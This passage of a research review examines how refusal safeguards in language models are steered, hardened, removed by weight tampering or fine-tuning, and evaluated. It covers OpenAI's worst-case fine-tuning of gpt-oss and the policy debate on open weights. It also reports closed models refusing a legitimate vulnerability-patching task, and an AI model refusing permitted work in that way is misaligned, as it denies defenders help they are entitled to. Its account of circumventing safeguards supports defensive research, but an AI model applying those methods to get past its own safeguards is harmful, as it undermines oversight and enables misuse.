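A developer can also steer a model towards safety during use, without changing its weights. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, held one refusal feature at a high value in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. At the stronger of two settings, refusals of unsafe prompts on one benchmark rose from 58 to 96 percent, but refusals of safe prompts rose from 6 to 68 percent. MMLU accuracy fell from 68.8 to 36.0 percent and accuracy on school mathematics from 82.5 to 35.6 percent. The model didn't refuse any of these test questions, so the steering must have damaged its ability to answer them.

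Instructing the model to consider safety raised its refusal rate on unsafe prompts to only 69.5 percent. But it changed both ability scores by about a point at most, and it protected against multi-turn attacks slightly better than steering did.

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) obtained a better trade-off by choosing features differently. Their method compares the same harmful request on its own and inside a jailbreak, looking only at the request's tokens, and uses a statistical test to pick out features that consistently become more or less active in the jailbreak. During use, it shifts those features back by the average difference, multiplied by a chosen strength. If a feature averages 5 in the plain request and 1 in the jailbreak, the shift at strength 1 is +4. Good protection often took tens or hundreds of features,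 which may partly explain why a single feature did so badly in Phi-3 Mini.

Assogba and colleagues also retrained both older defences on four models. Each table cell gives a safety score under 12 prompt attacks, then a score for following ordinary instructions, both out of 100. The SAE column uses the strongest setting that lowered no ability measure by more than 10 points.

| Model | No defence | SAE steering | Rerouting | Latent adversarial training |
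|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 / 65.7 | 63.3 / 56.4 | 83.2 / 46.3 | 91.3 / 44.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 / 81.1 | 70.5 / 71.9 | 87.4 / 35.0 | 99.3 / 25.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 / 84.5 | 74.1 / 77.7 | 74.3 / 85.3 | 99.8 / 17.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 / 80.2 | 70.4 / 72.8 | 86.2 / 77.0 | 79.5 / 76.5 |

Latent adversarial training appears to damage models much more here than in the original experiments. Sheshadri and colleagues measured knowledge and conversation, whereas the damage here was mostly to instruction-following. MMLU accuracy hardly changed here either on three of the four models. Different training settings may also have contributed, since both trained defences did little damage to Qwen and beat SAE steering there on both scores.

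Assogba and colleagues judge rerouting harshly because its answers were not fluent, but they measured fluency on harmful requests, where rerouting is supposed to garble the answers.

A commercial moderation filter applied to the prompts, a much simpler defence that leaves the model unchanged, did better than SAE steering at the setting in the table. The filter gave safety scores of 79 to 84. Against an attacker model that adapts its prompts to the target's replies, the filter scored 36 to 39 and SAE steering scored 25 to 36. Steering could score higher, but only by reducing the model's ability further. The filter's ability scores came from the unfiltered model, so they don't account for any harmless prompts the filter would have blocked.

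Zou and colleagues also used internal information without steering, by training a small classifier to read the activations and stop the answer when it detected harm. On Llama 3 8B, this reduced average compliance over five tests from 32.6 to 6.8 percent. Rerouting reduced it to 3.1 percent at the same rate of needless refusals. The attacks were not designed to evade the classifier, so an attacker who tried to evade it would probably do better.

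### Does a repair cover other failures?

A model trained to withstand some perturbations may not withstand others. Latent adversarial training covers only changes below the size limit, at the chosen layers and on the training requests, and its inner step may miss the worst of these changes. When Yu and colleagues removed the refusal direction from a model trained this way, it complied with 45 percent of requests, only slightly less than a model with ordinary refusal training. Mishra and colleagues' hardened model showed the same weakness, withstanding a simple text attack but not steering.

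Training can also make other failures worse. Casper and colleagues found that some versions of each of the three methods they compared strengthened trojans in Llama 2, and that training an image classifier against input changes often made it more vulnerable to new kinds of attack.

The main argument for training on varied failures is that if a safeguard can fail through several mechanisms, training on a thousand examples of one may not fix the others. One reason to doubt this is Sheshadri and colleagues' speculation that a single change shared across many requests might target the model's most important harmful mechanism better than a separate change for each request.

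None of the experiments above compares varied internal failures with the same number of copies of a single failure. The closest evidence comes from Zou and colleagues, who trained separate models on six categories of harmful text. Each model resisted its own category well, and training on broad categories carried over to other categories better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. But these categories differ in subject, and the same internal weakness could affect all six.

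Some evidence suggests that protection can extend to new steering vectors. In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced one component of a model with a version trained to preserve refusal while a vector steered the model towards accepting correction. They then discarded that vector and fitted new ones with existing methods. For one method with no safety objective, compliance with harmful requests from three unseen datasets fell from 42.5 to 14.4 percent on Gemma 3 4B. However, the new vectors served the same purpose at the same layer as the original, and none was designed to defeat refusal.

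The roughly independent refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found could be used to test whether training against varied interventions makes a safeguard stronger. A researcher could train one copy of a model on 1,000 examples with a single direction removed, and another on 250 examples for each of four directions. The researcher would then test both copies with a fifth direction and a set of prompt attacks, none of them used in training. If the second copy resisted these better, with no more needless refusals and no greater loss of ability, variety would have helped. The researcher should also repeat the original search on both copies, because a model that withstands the old intervention may still fail under a slightly different one.

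## What follows for open-weight models?

Once a model's weights are public, it matters much less whether a prompt can trigger an internal failure, because anyone who downloads the weights can change the activations directly. The developer also can't replace the model for every user at once, as the developer of a closed model can after retraining it. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and the old copies keep working.

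Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, they write that a developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to see how people use the model, detect patterns of abuse or trace a harmful use to its source. The release is irreversible, whereas a developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later.

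Refusal training does little to stop someone who has a model's weights and wants harmful answers, but it is still useful in other settings. Many companies host open-weight models behind a chat interface where customers can only send prompts, so prompt attacks still matter there. Developers who adapt an open model for legitimate purposes also need safeguards that survive fine-tuning, since training on harmless data can accidentally weaken refusal.

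### What it costs to remove refusal

Arditi and colleagues estimate that removing the refusal direction costs less than five dollars, even for a large model. Fine-tuning costs more, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who used it to undo the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing. Neither sum would deter anyone who can afford to run such a model.

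The two attacks differ more in their effects than in the resources they require. Removing a direction only exposes what the model can already do, while fine-tuning can also teach it new material. Fine-tuning is therefore the better attack for someone who wants the model to be more capable as well as compliant.

Only one person has to carry out either attack, because that person can upload the altered weights for everyone else to download. If 1,000 people download a version that cost $200 to make, the cost comes to 20 cents each. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that such "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public.

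*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* also cites work that removed a closed model's protections through its developer's fine-tuning service. But a developer that runs such a service can screen the training data, close the customer's account and delete the altered model.

Hardware is a more serious obstacle to misusing the largest open models. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, far more than an ordinary computer has. Tse and colleagues conclude that at the frontier, the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. The hardware barrier is independent of the safeguard and weakens as hardware gets cheaper and smaller models improve.

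### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated possible harm from how often the model refuses unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI object that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker will change. So before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, they tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could.

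Researchers at OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They then simulated this attacker using the company's best training methods. In one stage of reinforcement learning, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

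Next, they trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, with a web browser and specialist data. The released model had scored about zero on one test of long answers about biological threats because it refused to answer, so that score measured the safeguard and showed almost nothing about the model's knowledge. The retrained model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 percent on the same test. It still fell short of experts on tests of finding errors in laboratory protocols.

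Wallace and colleagues compared the result with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged below its "High" threshold for biological risk. A model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help creating known biological threats. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on one of the four internal tests and worse on the others. On outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the two were about equal, and gpt-oss scored 3 to 5 points above the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

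The comparison with other open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same harmful training. Even so, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

Training for cybersecurity achieved much less. The original model never refused the test tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Gains on the hardest competition problems were within the margin of error, and the model completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early.

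This explanation makes the cybersecurity result a poor guide to newer models, which are much better at long tasks. Mistral, a French developer, reports that its open-weight Mistral Large 4 solves 93 percent of the 40 exercises in Cybench, which are drawn from security competitions. A worst-case study of a 2026 model would need to start from that model's own abilities.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached the High threshold in either field. The results contributed to the decision to release the model. OpenAI was judging its own product, although it took outside advice and published results of a kind that other developers rarely report.

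Like any search, the study gives only a lower bound on the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and that further pretraining might have restored some of the missing knowledge. They also did not search for internal interventions. Such a search would probably have made little difference to refusal, which retraining had already almost eliminated, but it might have found ability that training did not bring out.

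They also distinguish marginal risk, which is what a release adds to the models already available, from absolute risk. Suppose each new open model scores 3 points above the best existing one on a dangerous task. A developer who looks only at marginal risk could approve ten such releases because each adds little, even though together they raise the best score by 30 points.

### What two 2026 releases disclosed

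Mistral previewed Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and held back the weights until the end of the month. In the meantime, it gave cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities a version with less moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. Testing this version comes closer to a worst-case test than counting refusals does, because an outsider could make something similar from the weights. It is still milder than OpenAI's test, in which testers deliberately trained the model for harm.

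The model also changed during the month. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three more weeks of training had raised its coding and cyber-defence scores. Its score on one test of work in a computer terminal rose from 28 to 41 percent. Findings from early in the preview might therefore understate what the released model can do.

Mistral's release announcement reports that the model refused 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate the company measured among open models. The requests came from three public benchmarks, including JailbreakBench. A company that hosts the model can use this figure, but it describes the model with its safeguards intact, a limitation that Wallace and colleagues criticised. After an attack that brings refusals close to zero, a model that started at 97 percent is no safer than one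 that started at 51 percent, the lowest rate in Mistral's comparison.

Amazon (2026) released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December and compared it with other models on 12 benchmarks of coding, science and professional work, none of which tests safeguards. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets out how the company identifies, assesses and manages severe risks, but this general process doesn't establish whether anyone fine-tuned or steered Ergo to find its worst-case behaviour.

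Even if all developers published tampering tests, their results would be hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues describe a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation in this field, because studies use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. A useful disclosure would have to name the attacks, give their budgets and report what the model could do afterwards.

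### Training safeguards to survive tampering

Latent adversarial training prepares a model for changes to its activations. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues apply the same idea to changes in the weights. Their program repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjusts the original weights so that the attack works less well. In simplified form, the objective is

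minimise over θ: H(attack(θ)) + λ × R(θ)

θ stands for the weights, and attack(θ) for the weights after the simulated fine-tuning. H is high when the attacked model does well at the harmful task, R is high when the unattacked model has lost ordinary abilities, and λ sets the balance between them. Calculating the exact effect of each adjustment through hundreds of simulated training steps would take too much computation, so the program approximates it.

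Suppose version A of a model scores 26 percent on a test of hazardous knowledge, where guessing gives 25, and version B scores 30. After an attacker fine-tunes both, A scores 70 and B scores 40. Ordinary unlearning would favour A because it looks safer on release, while tamper-resistant training favours B because it scores lower after the attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues report that their safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Their method also held up best against tampering in Che and colleagues' comparison, though it reduced fluency.

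*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Qi, Wei and colleagues, examines this defence and an earlier one. It shows that small changes to an attack, even a different random seed, can defeat a safeguard that looked durable in the original tests. The seed affects details such as the order of the training examples, and an attacker can change it with no extra effort.

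If a defence fails in one of every five runs, a developer who tests it once has an 80 percent chance of seeing it succeed. An attacker who tries five times has a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of breaking it at least once. With open weights, the attacker can make these attempts in private and keep only the version that worked. Developers should therefore report the worst of many runs along with the average.

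Later work has not settled the matter in favour of the defences. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) concludes that simple attacks can work against fine-tuning defences. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper, urges developers to build safeguards into open-weight models but describes the available methods as early-stage and technically demanding.

### Leaving the knowledge out

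A developer can also try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data. A fast first stage let most documents through, and a slower classifier examined the rest. The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as existing defences added after pretraining could withstand. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They measured dangerous knowledge with proxy questions, so the results don't show directly how much the models could help with a real attack.

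Missing knowledge is harder to restore than suppressed willingness because the attacker has to supply the facts that the model never learned, which takes much more information than changing whether it complies. Compliance is a yes-or-no choice, and a model that refuses may still have all the knowledge it needs to answer, so one steering vector can be enough to make it comply.

A rough calculation shows the difference in scale. A steering vector for Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, it holds about 8 kilobytes, as much as 1,400 words of plain English. Choosing one feature from a dictionary of 131,072 supplies only 17 bits. The 300 million tokens used against the filtered models contain over a gigabyte of text, roughly 150,000 times as much as the vector. An internal search can find a switch for knowledge that is already there, but it can't put a scientific literature into a model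 through a switch. (The model might still work out some missing facts from related ones, which this calculation ignores.)

This also explains why unlearning after pretraining has been so easy to undo. A single step of fine-tuning restored the targeted knowledge in most of Che and colleagues' unlearned models, and one step is far too little training to teach a subject.

Data filtering has to be thorough to work. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused its existing filters for hazardous content and also cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut. After being trained not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Halving the data probably left enough examples of most facts, since a fact found in 100 documents would still appear in about 50.

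O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), some unlearning methods protected against this in the same experiments, but the protection did not survive tampering, so the problem remains unsolved.

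Lack of background knowledge might still limit what a model can do with a search tool. Human experts find answers on the web more effectively than novices, and knowledgeable models could have the same advantage. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* calls for a direct comparison of models with and without relevant knowledge on realistic tasks, and says nobody has yet run one on large models. Without that comparison, it is hard to judge how much filtering improves safety when a model has internet access.

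Filtering suits some subjects much better than others. A general-purpose assistant can do without detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens, but a security assistant needs to understand how attacks work and would lose much of its value without that knowledge. Mistral advertises its model's ability to reproduce real software vulnerabilities because defenders often have to prove that a flaw exists before they fix it.

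Outsiders also can't easily check whether a developer filtered its training data, because releasing the weights doesn't reveal what data the model was trained on. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores companies on disclosure, gives Mistral zero for information on how it acquires training data. An auditor can test whether a model recovers dangerous knowledge suspiciously quickly, but that is only indirect evidence about filtering.

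### Public dictionaries and search methods

Public SAEs help both auditors and attackers. Tse and colleagues count realistic red-teaming among the benefits of openness, since testers can use the same tools as an adversary. Much of the evidence about how refusal works comes from researchers who could intervene in open models without asking the developer. A published dictionary such as Gemma Scope 2 lets a small group do this work without first training its own SAEs at every layer.

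The dictionary currently adds little for an attacker. Someone who wants a model to stop refusing can use a hand-built direction for a few dollars or download a version that somebody else has altered. A feature search can save that person at most the cost of the cheapest alternative that gets the same result. As long as that cost is below $200, withholding the dictionary protects very little.

That could change if safeguards improve. Suppose a future model's safeguards withstand fine-tuning and the removal of known refusal directions, but still fail when one particular combination of features is changed. A public dictionary of the model's features might save an attacker a lot of work, and published instructions for the attack would save even more. The developer would also gain more from running the same search, so the best time to run it is before releasing the weights.

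The usual way of disclosing software flaws works badly for open-weight models. A researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the developer first and publishes after a fix is available. This delay gives honest users time to install the fixed version, but attackers can keep the old one, which still has the flaw.

Researchers can still choose how much detail to publish. Wallace and colleagues described their training in general terms, kept the altered models private and argued that the benefit of being open about the process outweighed the help it might give attackers. The same compromise suits searches over internal interventions. Researchers can report how many distinct failures a search found, how strong the controls were and whether a repair worked, but leave out the features and intervention strengths that defeat a particular model's safeguards.

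### The case for openness and the case for restriction

NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face favour open models, while Anthropic and OpenAI prefer to keep frontier models closed, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss shows that a company can keep its strongest models closed while releasing weaker ones openly.

Control is the main commercial argument for openness. Amazon's customers wanted to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. Mistral also argues for openness on security grounds, because an organisation under attack could find that its model will not help, or could lose access to the model during the incident. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero on one test that requires reproducing a real vulnerability and then patching it, because they refused the task.

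Some of this benefit doesn't require public weights. During its preview, Mistral gave vetted partners a less restricted model while keeping the weights private, and a developer of closed models could do the same. But such access depends on the developer's permission and servers, and customers concerned about sovereignty want to avoid that dependence. Tse and colleagues also list privacy, research by less wealthy groups and adaptation to neglected languages as benefits of open weights.

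The case for restricting open-weight models is that their release can't be reversed and the available safeguards are weak. If a model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, its developer can restrict access the same day if the model is closed, but can only hope that few people misuse it if the weights are open. Tse and colleagues apply this argument to misuse and accidents. They leave out the risk of AI systems escaping human control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

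Much of the disagreement is about what happens if one developer withholds a model. Hossain and colleagues write that frontier open-weight models trail closed ones by only several months. If a comparable open model already exists, withholding another has little effect on attackers and deprives defenders of an option. If the model would be the first open one with a dangerous ability, withholding it could give defenders months to prepare. Worst-case testing helps a developer find out which situation it is in.

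Official advice has mostly favoured openness with closer monitoring. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to act as models improved. In July 2025 the White House went further in *America's AI Action Plan*, which encouraged developing open-weight models. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, exempt open models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

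International bodies have put more weight on the dangers without calling for a general ban. As Tse and colleagues report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that the benefits of openness may outweigh the additional risk of releasing weights. The UN's scientific panel on AI urgently calls for shared risk thresholds. The Chinese standards committee TC260 recommends that developers and open-source communities work together to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify who is responsible for security.

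Tse and colleagues say that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. They propose acting at lower levels of capability than for closed models, because access controls and monitoring can reduce some of the risk from a closed model. The relevant capability for such a threshold is what the model can do without its refusals, since a capable attacker can remove them within days of release.
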